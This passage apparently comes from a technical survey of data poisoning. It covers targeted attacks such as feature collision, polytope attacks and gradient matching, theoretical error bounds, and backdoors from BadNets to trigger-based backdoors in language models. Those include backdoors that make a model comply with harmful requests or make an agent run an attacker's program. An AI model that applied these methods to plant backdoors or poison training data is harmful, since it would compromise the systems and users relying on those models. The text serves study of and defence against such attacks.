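To count as a group attack, an attack must damage predictions on inputs the attacker has never seen, which is hard to check for very small groups. When Jagielski and colleagues divided their data into 400 clusters, some clusters had no members in the test set, so they could not measure how well an attack generalised within those clusters.

The number of training examples from a group is a poor measure of the group's size. A face recognition system may be trained on a single photograph of someone and later be given hundreds more. An attacker who relabels that photograph changes only one training example, but the attack damages a group if the system then misidentifies the person in every new picture, rather than a single prediction if it fails only on the original.

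Even an attacker who cares only about a fixed list of inputs does better when those inputs are similar. Jagielski and colleagues used Witches' Brew, an existing targeted attack on image classifiers, against 30 photographs at a time with 500 poisoned images, which they describe as a 1% budget. The attack succeeded on 7.2% of the photographs when they were picked at random from one class, and on 13.4% when all 30 came from the same cluster. This is still a targeted attack, but it relies on the same structure in the data as a group attack.

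An attack that makes a model repeat a false fact however the question is phrased also fits the definition of a group attack. The filter function selects all prompts whose correct answer depends on the fact, and the attacker can't list them in advance. By this definition, belief manipulation is a group attack, even though *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* describes its effect as global. It can affect every user, but only when they ask about the chosen comparison. If the model repeats the falsehood only in response to one exact sentence, the attack targets a single input.

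The target group is harder to define when an attacker plants a false claim than when the targets are census records, which either match the chosen traits or don't. A model that has learned that a safe vaccine is dangerous may also give bad advice about travel, pregnancy or school admission. Whether those answers count as target damage or collateral damage depends on which prompts the filter includes. The attacker also has only limited control over how far the claim affects the model's other answers.

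## Changing the prediction for one chosen input

A targeted attack makes a model give a wrong answer about a specific input that the attacker leaves unaltered. Often the attacker has no chance to alter it. At a staffed building entrance, for example, a guard would stop anyone who tried to fool the face recognition camera with a disguise. The victim can't discover the attack by measuring clean accuracy, because one more error in a test set of 10,000 lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

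An attacker who controls the labels can add mislabelled copies of the target to the training data. Most research on targeted attacks deals with the harder case of clean labels, where the attacker must make a model misclassify one picture by training it on other, correctly labelled pictures.

### Tracing a prediction back to the training data

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used them to find the training examples behind a neural network's predictions, and then turned them into an attack. For a training example z and a test input t:

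> change in the parameters per unit of extra weight on z = −H⁻¹∇L(z)
>
> change in the loss on t per unit of extra weight on z = −∇L(t) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

As before, ∇L is the slope of the loss, and H describes how the slope of the training loss changes with the parameters. An example z has a large influence on t if the model fits it poorly, which makes ∇L(z) large, and if the resulting change in the parameters raises the loss on the rest of the training data only slightly, which H⁻¹ measures.

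The attacker wants to know how to alter z, not how to weight it. If M again describes how the slope changes with the example itself, a small alteration δ changes the loss on t by an amount proportional to

> −∇L(t) · H⁻¹Mδ

This is the calculation that Biggio and colleagues used against support vector machines, except that the attacker measures the loss on one test input instead of a whole validation set. Koh and Liang avoid writing out H by approximating the product of H⁻¹ and ∇L(t) directly. They compute this product once per target and reuse it to compare all the training images.

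The attack moves every pixel of a training image a small step in the direction that raises the loss on the target, retrains the model, and repeats this up to 100 times. Koh and Liang tested it on Inception v3, a large image network. They froze its feature extractor and trained only the last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 photographs. The clean model classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. Altering a single training image, chosen separately for each target, flipped the prediction for 57% of those 591. Altering two images flipped 77%, and ten flipped all but one.

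Ambiguous training images were the most useful to the attacker. One photograph showed both a dog and a fish, and the model was less confident about it than about any other training image. Altering it flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 photographs of one dog in various poses. The alterations were too small to change any image's 8-bit representation, the rounded pixel values that an ordinary image file stores. If this is literally true, saving the image to such a file would erase the poison, so an attacker who publishes pictures online would need a slightly larger change.

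### Moving a correctly labelled image next to the target

*Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simpler method, feature collision. The attacker picks a target t, such as a photograph of a fish, and a base image b from the class that the model should wrongly assign to it, such as a dog. The attacker then looks for a poisoned image p that looks like the dog but has the fish's features:

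> p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f is the feature extractor. The first term measures how far the image's features are from the target's, the second measures how far its pixels are from the base image's, and β sets the balance between them. The attacker alternates between moving the features closer to the target's and moving the pixels back towards the base image's.

A person labels the poisoned image "dog". The unpoisoned classifier would classify it as a fish, so training has to move the boundary to fit the label. The fish photograph has nearly the same features, so it usually ends up on the dog side too. In the experiments, one poisoned image rotated the boundary by an average of 23 degrees.

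Shafahi and colleagues used the same task and the same frozen network as Koh and Liang. They attacked each of 1,099 test images with one poisoned image, and every attack succeeded. Clean accuracy, which had been 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by at most 0.4. The attack also worked when no pixel value changed by more than 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, a change that an image file can store.

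The researchers point out that the perfect score depends on the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison. The attacker also knew the exact feature extractor, which is realistic only when the victim builds on a publicly available network.

A single poisoned image stopped working when the victim retrained every layer. The researchers tested this by updating a small pretrained network on CIFAR-10 with the poison included. The poison exploits a flaw in the feature extractor, which assigns similar features to the poisoned image of a frog and an image of an aeroplane. Retraining corrected this flaw by adjusting the early layers until the poisoned frog had the features of a frog again, while the aeroplane's features stayed the same and the final decision boundary hardly moved.

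To keep the two together, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it:

> new base image = γ × target + (1 − γ) × old base image

They set γ to 20% or 30% and used many different base images, so that the network couldn't easily find features that separated all of the poison from the target. With 50 poisoned images, they got the network to classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of attempts. Attacks succeeded on 70% of aeroplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with low confidence, compared with 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes. One weakness is that someone who looks closely may see the faint, blended copy of the target in the poisoned images.

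### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also tends to fail when the attacker doesn't know the victim's feature extractor. A poisoned dog image that collides with a fish image in a surrogate model may lie far from it in another network, which computes different features. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tried to make the images collide in several surrogates at once. Each poisoned image then had to satisfy so many constraints that visible parts of the target appeared in it, such as a fish's tail in a photograph of a hook.

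Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, surrounds the target with several poisoned images instead of placing one on top of it. Suppose that each image had a single number as its feature and that the classifier had a single boundary. If the classifier assigns poisoned images at 3 and 9 to class A, it must also assign a target at 7 to class A, so neither poisoned image has to be close to the target. With many features, the equivalent condition is that the target's features are a weighted average of the poisoned images' features, with no negative weights. Zhu and colleagues prove that every linear classifier that assigns all the poisoned images to class A will then assign the target to class A too. If the target's features are not such an average, at least one linear classifier can separate the target from the poisoned images.

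The attacker uses m surrogates with feature extractors φ₁ to φₘ and k poisoned images p₁ to pₖ:

> choose the images and the weights c to minimise the sum over i of ‖φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²
>
> where the weights for each surrogate are at least 0 and add up to 1, and no pixel changes by more than a fixed limit

Dividing by the size of the target's features stops a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum. The weights may differ between surrogates because the target only has to lie inside the enclosed region in each one. In an unknown network, the target is more likely to fall inside a region than to match a single point. Zhu and colleagues report success rates above 50% with 1% of the training set poisoned, without access to the victim's outputs or architecture. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the target lies inside the region in the victim's network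 and the victim's classifier fits the poison, and it ensures neither condition.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that the optimisation has no reason to continue once the target has just entered the region. The target therefore tends to end up near the edge, where a small difference between the surrogate and the victim can put it outside again. Their version fixes every weight at 1/k, so that the average of the poisoned images' features has to match the target's:

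> choose the images to minimise the sum over i of ‖φᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²

This puts the target near the middle and removes the search for weights, which had taken most of the computing time. With 18 surrogates, the older method needed about 17 hours on a graphics processor to make five poisoned images. The new method was 11 to 12 times faster. It raised the average success rate by 7.44% when the victim trained only the last layer and by 26.75% when the victim fine-tuned the whole network.

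An attacker seldom knows the exact photograph that the finished model will receive, so Aghakhani and colleagues also designed the poison around several photographs of the same object, taken from different angles, without adding more poisoned images. The attack then worked on 49.56% of new photographs of that object, over 16% more than when they used a single photograph. Such an attack damages predictions about a small group of inputs, not just one.

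### When the network starts from random values

All of these methods depend on features that the attacker can compute in advance, which is much harder when the victim trains from scratch.

Earlier researchers had found the bilevel problem intractable for deep networks and had avoided it with shortcuts such as feature collision. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximates it instead. The attacker trains surrogate models, calculates how the next few training steps would change them, and adjusts the poison so that those steps make the wrong answer about the target more likely. According to the paper, this was the first clean-label attack to succeed against networks trained from scratch. The back-gradient attack had failed to raise a convolutional network's overall error, and its designers had suggested that neural networks might be more resilient than other models, but changing a single prediction turned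 out to be more achievable.

Gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues introduced in *Witches' Brew* (2021), avoids looking ahead. Suppose that the attacker could add the target t to the training data with the wrong label y′. Each training step would then move the parameters against the slope ∇L(t, y′), which makes the model more likely to answer y′. The attacker can't add this example, but can alter correctly labelled images so that training on them moves the parameters in the same direction:

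> choose the alterations δ to minimise 1 − cos(∇L(t, y′), Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ))

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its correct label, and cos the cosine of the angle between the two slopes. The expression is zero when they point in exactly the same direction. If the victim then takes a small training step of size η on the poisoned images, the target's loss under the wrong label changes by about

> −η ∇L(t, y′) · Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

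When the two slopes roughly agree, their product is positive and the loss falls. The model then learns about the target as if it were in the training data with the wrong label, even though it is never there.

The attacker computes the slopes for the parameters of every layer in a surrogate already trained on clean data, so the method doesn't need a fixed feature extractor. But it assumes that slopes which agree in the surrogate will also agree often enough in the victim's network, whose parameters change throughout training.

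### The 2021 benchmark

By 2020, researchers had tested the methods separately, with different networks, datasets and poisoning budgets. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues compared them under common conditions in *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* (2021). According to a summary of the results by Aghakhani and colleagues, their own method did best when the victim trained only the last layer of a pretrained network. When the attacker knew the feature extractor, its success rates were more than 50% higher than those of the next best attack.

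Training from scratch gave a different ranking. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded in 26% of attempts, and every other attack in fewer than 3%. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of attempts and gradient matching in 32%, while the other attacks mostly failed. Bullseye polytope's success is surprising because its design assumes a pretrained feature extractor. An attack's ranking on one dataset therefore did not reliably predict its ranking on another.

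The benchmark showed that a method with a 100% success rate in its original paper could fail almost every time under other conditions. But the benchmark, like most later work, reported averages over randomly selected targets.

### What the average hides

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined targets individually in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*. They used gradient matching to try to make networks misclassify each of the first 100 aeroplane photographs in CIFAR-10's test set as each of the nine other classes, for a total of 900 attacks. The attacker knew the victim's data, architecture and training procedure, and imperceptibly altered 1% of the training images. For each attack, the researchers trained eight networks from different random starting values and counted a trial as a success only if the network predicted the chosen wrong class.

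The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks were close to this average. Of the 900 attacks, 58.67% succeeded in all eight trials, while 17.44% succeeded in at most three. The average is also much higher than the benchmark's 26% for the same method on the same dataset. However, Xu and colleagues tested only aeroplanes and an attacker with full knowledge, so the difference doesn't show that the attack has improved that much. They cite the benchmark as evidence that attacks are much less effective when the attacker has to rely on surrogates.

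To explain the differences between targets, they measured how consistently clean networks classify each test image:

> consistency = correct predictions of the image ÷ all predictions of the image, over every starting point and every pass through the training data

They call this measure ergodic prediction accuracy. For CIFAR-10 they trained 100 networks for 40 passes each, which gives 4,000 predictions per image. If the predicted class keeps changing during training, the image is probably close to a decision boundary, and a little poison may be enough to change the final prediction.

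In a separate experiment with 72,000 trials, Xu and colleagues attacked the 50 most and 50 least consistently classified images of every class. The most consistently classified images were harder to attack in all ten classes. For aeroplanes, the success rate was 47.28% on the most consistently classified images and 93.83% on the least.

Part of this gap may come from images that the clean model already gets wrong. Clean networks classified one photograph of a car correctly only 2.75% of the time. Attacks on it succeeded in 98.61% of trials, but the model would probably have misclassified it anyway. If the clean model already answers with the class the attacker chose, the attack counts as a success even if the poisoning had no effect. Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and class from a later analysis for this reason, but they don't mention doing so for this one.

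Two of their other tests avoid this problem. In one, they tried to make the model classify aeroplanes as birds, and used only images that the finished clean model classified correctly with very high confidence. Images with an average consistency of 99.55% were misclassified in 46.8% of trials, while those with an average consistency of 92.49% were misclassified in 90.5%. The final confidence scores did not show this difference. In the other test, the victim trained only the last layer of an otherwise frozen network, and every clean model classified all the target images correctly at the end of training. Bullseye polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the consistent images and 94.7% of the inconsistent ones. Feature collision succeeded on only 1.2% and 28.4%, compared with 100% on dogs and fish.

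Poisoning more of the training set helped less than attacking an easier target. The success rate against ten consistently classified images rose from 63.8% with 1% of the training set poisoned to 77.5% with 2%, but was no higher with 3% or 5%. Poisoning 0.1% was enough for a 70% success rate against ten inconsistently classified images. An attacker with 50 poisoned images and an easy target can therefore do about as well as one with 2,500 and a hard target.

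Gao and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to be easier to fool. This doesn't contradict the results of Xu and colleagues, who compared different inputs to models of the same kind, whereas Gao and colleagues compared different models. A more accurate model can be easier to poison on average and still be hardest to poison on the inputs that are easy for it to predict correctly.

Consistency separates the extremes well, but most images lie between them, where it is less useful for predicting whether an attack will succeed. For 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was stronger for bullseye polytope, at −0.511.

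It also doesn't take account of which wrong class the attacker wants, although this makes a large difference. Averaged over 100 aeroplanes, gradient matching succeeded 57% of the time towards the hardest class and 74% of the time towards the easiest. To capture this, Xu and colleagues start from a clean model and calculate the step that would teach it the wrong answer about the target directly. The poisoning distance is the smallest step size at which the model gives that answer:

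> poisoning distance = the smallest η > 0 for which a model with parameters θ − η∇L(t, y′) classifies t as y′

Computing this distance requires no poisoning and takes 1.3 seconds for all nine wrong classes. In eight of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the distance was shorter for the easiest wrong class than for the hardest. For horses it was clearly longer, and for cats the two distances were almost the same.

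### The failure on TinyImageNet

The consistency measure failed on TinyImageNet. Xu and colleagues attacked images from one class, with two other classes as the targets, and poisoned 50 images, or 0.05% of the training set. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| How consistently clean networks classify the target | Gradient matching, class 1 | Gradient matching, class 2 | Bullseye polytope, class 1 | Bullseye polytope, class 2 |
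|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most consistent | 65.6 | 78.1 | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Middle | 84.4 | 93.8 | 62.5 | 68.8 |
| Least consistent | 25.0 | 53.1 | 34.4 | 75.0 |

In three of the four columns, the images that should have been the easiest to attack were the hardest. Only the bullseye polytope attack towards class 2 gave the expected order. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting. TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so the networks never learn the classes well, and their predictions during training are too noisy to reveal much about an image.

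The numbers of targets were probably tiny, too. All twelve rates are multiples of 1/32, which would fit four images with eight trials each. The table is therefore a reason not to apply the measure to harder datasets, but only weak evidence that the relationship is reversed there.

An attacker can exploit these differences only if any of several targets will do. Someone who wants to embarrass a company with any mistake can choose an easy target, but an attacker who needs to get one particular face past a camera can't switch to an easier one. Xu and colleagues recommend testing attacks on the hardest targets, since an attack's success on inputs near a decision boundary is weak evidence that it will work on others. A defender would first protect the targets that are easiest to attack.

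### Why choosing poison after seeing the input is so powerful

Experiments can only show how known attacks perform against known models. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) instead examines the lowest error any learner can achieve when the attacker sees both the training set and the test input before choosing the poison.

The newsletter example from the discussion of general degradation shows why this attacker is stronger. Suppose that a user receives 20 newsletters, each making up 1.5% of the mail, and that the user's opinion of one doesn't help predict their opinion of the others. The filter trains on 10,000 emails, including about 150 copies of each newsletter, and the attacker can change 300 of the emails (3%). An indiscriminate attacker must choose one poisoned training set for all future mail. Relabelling 75 copies of a newsletter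 creates a tie between the two labels, so 300 changes are enough to create ties for four newsletters, which make up 6% of the mail.

Now suppose the attacker first sees which email the filter will have to classify. If it is one of the 20 newsletters, the attacker can relabel all 150 copies of it and still have half of the budget left. The filter has no other evidence about that newsletter, so it learns the wrong label. With the same budget, 30% of the mail is now vulnerable instead of 6%, because the attacker can target whichever of the 20 newsletters the filter has to classify.

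In the formal definition, the difference is a matter of order. Let η be the budget as a share of the n training examples. The error that Hanneke and colleagues study is

> the probability, over a random training set S and a random input x, that some S′ differing from S in at most ηn examples makes the learner misclassify x

S′ can depend on x. For an indiscriminate attacker, S′ has to be the same for every x.

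The vulnerable share grows with the number of newsletters if the filter must learn about each one separately. In learning theory, the measure of this is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs to which the available models can assign the two labels in every possible combination. It is at least 20 for a filter that can give 20 newsletters any combination of labels, and 11 for a linear classifier with ten features.

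Hanneke and colleagues prove that the best achievable error is proportional to ηd if one of the available models is always right and the attacker can change at least one example:

> a suitable learner keeps the error at or below 42ηd
>
> for any learner, some distribution of data forces an error of at least ηd/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller

The lower bound holds for all but trivial sets of models. Kearns and Li's limit for indiscriminate poisoning, β/(1 − β), does not depend on d, so an attacker who knows the input gains more from a complicated learning problem than one who doesn't.

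The proof of the upper bound uses a learner that splits the training set into about 7ηn parts, trains a separate model on each and takes a majority vote. With 10,000 emails and a budget of 0.1%, the attacker can change ten emails, and the learner trains 70 models on about 143 emails each. Those ten emails can affect at most ten models, or a seventh of the votes, so the attack succeeds only if many of the other models are already wrong.

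The factor of 42 comes from two steps. A standard learner trained on one clean part has an error of at most 7ηd, so on average at most that share of the votes is wrong. At least a sixth of the votes can therefore be wrong for at most 6 × 7ηd, or 42ηd, of the inputs. For every other input, fewer than a sixth of the votes are wrong and the attacker can change at most another sixth (allowing for rounding), so the wrong answer gets less than a third of the votes. The learner can also count the votes to find how many changed examples a particular prediction can withstand.

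These bounds show how the error grows, but they are too loose to predict its size precisely. For a linear classifier with ten features and a budget of 0.1%, the best achievable error is between 0.03% and 46%. For a neural network, whose VC dimension is usually very large, the upper bound exceeds 100% unless the budget is tiny. Hanneke and colleagues leave the large gap between the bounds as an open problem.

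### When no model is always right

The attacker gains even more when the correct answer is partly a matter of chance. Suppose that 10,000 training emails look identical and that the user marked each one as spam or legitimate by tossing a coin. No filter can do better than 50% on the next email. The two counts differ by more than 200 only about 5% of the time, and an attacker can shift the difference by 200 by relabeling 100 emails (1%). An attacker who has seen the user's label for the next email can therefore nearly always make the opposite label the majority, and a filter that follows the majority gets about 98% of such emails wrong.

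A deterministic learner always draws the same conclusion from the same data. Hanneke and colleagues prove that an attacker can force any such learner to make at least about twice as many errors as the best available model, with a budget that may shrink as the training set grows. They leave open whether a learner that makes random choices could do better.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, showed that it can. In the coin example, suppose the filter answers "spam" with a probability that rises evenly from 0 to 100% as the share of spam labels rises from 40% to 60%. Changing 1% of the labels then shifts the probability by only five points, so the error rises from 50% to 55% rather than to 98%. A wider range would weaken the attacker further, but the filter would then give the less common answer more often when the user does prefer one label.

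The best balance between these two effects gives an error about √(dη) above the best model's, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Chornomaz and colleagues achieve this with a learner that picks a model at random, strongly favouring models with few training errors. They also prove that no learner can do substantially better and that more data doesn't remove the problem. For small budgets, √(dη) is much larger than dη. With d = 1 and a budget of 1%, √(dη) is 10%, while dη is 1%.

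Chornomaz and colleagues prove that a learner can keep the same guarantee even when the attacker sees its random choices and can therefore treat it as deterministic. For instance, the filter could draw a threshold at random between 40% and 60% and answer "spam" whenever the share of spam labels exceeds it. An attacker who knows the threshold can change the answer only if the share is within one percentage point of it. It usually is not, because the filter draws the threshold after the user has marked the emails.

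## Backdoors: errors on any input that carries a trigger

A backdoor attacker only has to choose a trigger, such as a sticker or a phrase, before poisoning the training data, and can decide later which inputs to mark with it. In a targeted attack, the attacker has to know the input before poisoning the data.

The six numbers illustrate this if each also has a second value, a mark, which is 0 in all the clean data. The attacker adds a single example, an 8 with a mark of 10, and labels it A. This moves class A's mean to 3.5 with a mark of 2.5, while class B's stays at 8 with a mark of 0. The classifier that compares means still gets all six unmarked numbers right. But when the attacker gives 7, 8 or 9 a mark of 10, the model assigns it to class A, even though the poison contained no 7 or 9. A fainter mark requires more poison, so with a mark of 4, the attacker needs four copies of the poisoned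 example to get the same result.

### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a victim who outsources training and then checks the finished network's clean accuracy. The attack is simple:

1. Pick some of the training images at random.
2. Copy them and add the trigger to the copies.
3. Give the copies the label that the attacker wants.
4. Add the copies to the training set and train the network.

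The original images stay in the training set with their correct labels, so the network trains on pairs of images that differ only in the trigger and the label.

On handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in clean images. The researchers used the single pixel to try all 90 ways of making a network read one digit as another. The networks gave the attacker's label for at least 99.91% of marked images, and their error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the network had to read every marked digit as the next one up, so the answer depended on the digit as well as the pixel. The network did this for more than 99% of marked images. Some of its filters came to respond specifically to the trigger.

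The researchers then used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs and three triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The attack was meant to make the model classify stop signs carrying a trigger as speed-limit signs. All figures are in per cent.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
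| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Average clean accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 to 12 points. A victim who checked each class separately might have become suspicious.

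The experiments also gave the attacker a lot of freedom. Gu and colleagues report success on digits with marked images making up 10% of the training set, a large share by later standards. In some of those attacks they had to change training settings, which someone who only supplies data can't do.

A last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives when a victim adapts the network to a new task. After retraining on clean Swedish traffic signs, the network got 74.9% of unmarked signs right and 61.6% of marked ones. A network adapted from one without a backdoor got 70.2% of the marked signs right, so the backdoor had survived in a weakened form. The paper's abstract gives a larger drop of 25 points, but the researchers achieved it by multiplying the weights of the neurons that responded to the trigger, which is model poisoning rather than data poisoning.

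### Two goals in one objective

In the notation used for the other attacks, a backdoor attacker's bilevel problem has one term for clean inputs and one for marked inputs:

> choose P to minimise L(V, θ\*) + L(V_t, θ\*)
>
> where θ\* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

V is a set of clean inputs with their correct labels, and V_t contains the same inputs with the trigger added and the attacker's label. The first term keeps clean accuracy high, and the second plants the backdoor. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer can replace the second term with the negative of the loss on the triggered inputs with their correct labels.

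Gu and colleagues didn't have to solve this problem. They poisoned the training set with images that carry both the trigger and the attacker's label, so lowering the loss on these images during the victim's training also lowers the second term. An attacker can do this only if they can mislabel examples and are willing to leave the trigger visible in them.

### Kinds of trigger

A patch covers part of the image. A blended trigger covers all of it faintly:

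> marked image = (1 − α) × original image + α × pattern

A small α makes the pattern hard to see. An attacker can instead warp the image slightly, so that the trigger is a distortion with no colour or shape of its own. The trigger can also be a natural object, such as a pair of sunglasses, which looks innocent to a person and works in front of a camera, where the attacker can't edit pixels.

In text, the trigger can be a particular word, a sentence or a style of writing, according to Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger instead of its wording, and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%.

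### Keeping the poison plausible

In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker puts the trigger only on training images that already belong to the desired class, so every label is correct. A stop sign labelled "speed limit", by contrast, would look wrong to anyone who checked it. But the network can recognise a speed-limit sign without the trigger, so it may not learn to rely on the trigger. Attackers therefore alter the sign in the image until its usual features are hard for a network to recognise, which leaves the trigger as the easiest clue to the label.

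These images still contain the trigger, and an inspector may notice that many of them share the same odd patch. Hidden-trigger attacks remove it from the training data by adapting feature collision, the method from *Poison Frogs!*. Let b be an image from the class that the attacker wants the model to output, and s an image from another class:

> poisoned image = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(s with the trigger)‖², with x close to b

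Here f is the feature extractor. The poisoned image looks like b to a person and has the right label, but the network extracts features from it that resemble those of s with the trigger. During training, the model learns to associate those features with b's class. The attacker doesn't reveal the trigger until using the backdoor. Like feature collision, the method works best when the victim fine-tunes a network that the attacker knows.

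### 250 documents

Researchers long described the amount of poisoned text needed to backdoor a language model as a share of its training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, mostly assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed share means more poisoned documents as models grow.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.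 Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

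With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would need if every model's dataset had to contain the same share of poisoned documents as the smallest model's dataset does with 250.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
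|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

"Near-constant" allows the required number of poisoned documents to grow somewhat. The researchers tested only three amounts, so the true minimum could be 110 documents for one model and 240 for another. But they also tracked the models during training and found that backdoors appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents at every model size, especially in the runs with 500. This makes it unlikely that the required number grows nearly in proportion to the training data.

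The researchers also tested a trigger meant to make the model switch from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a point halfway through, and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Models needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training step, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate steps.

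### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to obey harmful requests when they contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and usually refused those containing a phrase similar to it.

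They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The switch to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

In a formula fitted to the Llama results, the required number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so enlarging the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only three or four poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

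The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the victim trains. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate (the size of each training step) to 16 times its lowest setting cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The order of the data also matters. When all the poisoned examples came first in Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards reduced the attack's success to nearly zero.

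### What the result leaves open

Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as datasets grow, because an attacker has more places to plant poisoned documents and needs about the same number of them. The largest model in their study had 13 billion parameters, so applying this argument to much larger models is an extrapolation.

The researchers leave open whether complex behaviours need more poisoned data. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

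The study also didn't establish whether such backdoors would survive the training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, though its evidence suggests they might not. To imitate safety training, the researchers taught models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and on Pythia the procedure almost eliminated it.

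### Harder behaviours need more poison

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to trigger a more complex behaviour, downloading and running an attacker's program, and measured it after the later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by writing computer commands.

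None of the five models trained with 250 poisoned documents ever did so. When roughly 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, the attack on the largest model succeeded for 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. The average success rates for single attempts were 50.9% and 1.8%.

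This limits the result of Souly and colleagues but doesn't refute it, because the two studies measured different behaviours at different stages of training. It also can't show whether success on the harder task depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. With 50,000 documents and the less effective trigger, the final success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, and success rates in repeated runs of the same configuration at the full dose had ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

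*SilentCall* (2026) addresses the question more directly for fine-tuning, with 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model and a backdoor that makes an agent send hidden requests to outside software. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. With about 1,000 or more, success was common regardless of the amount of clean data. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the number needed is about ten times higher than for a backdoor that switches languages. The amount of clean data also varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the study by Souly and colleagues.

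The choice of poisoned examples may also matter. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) is about learning to select sets of them that make backdoors in language models stronger. Many experiments can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more, because they change both together. For example, *BackdoorVLM* (2025) found that image triggers that worked poorly when 1% of a vision-language model's fine-tuning data was poisoned worked well at about 5%.

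### Why so little poison can be enough

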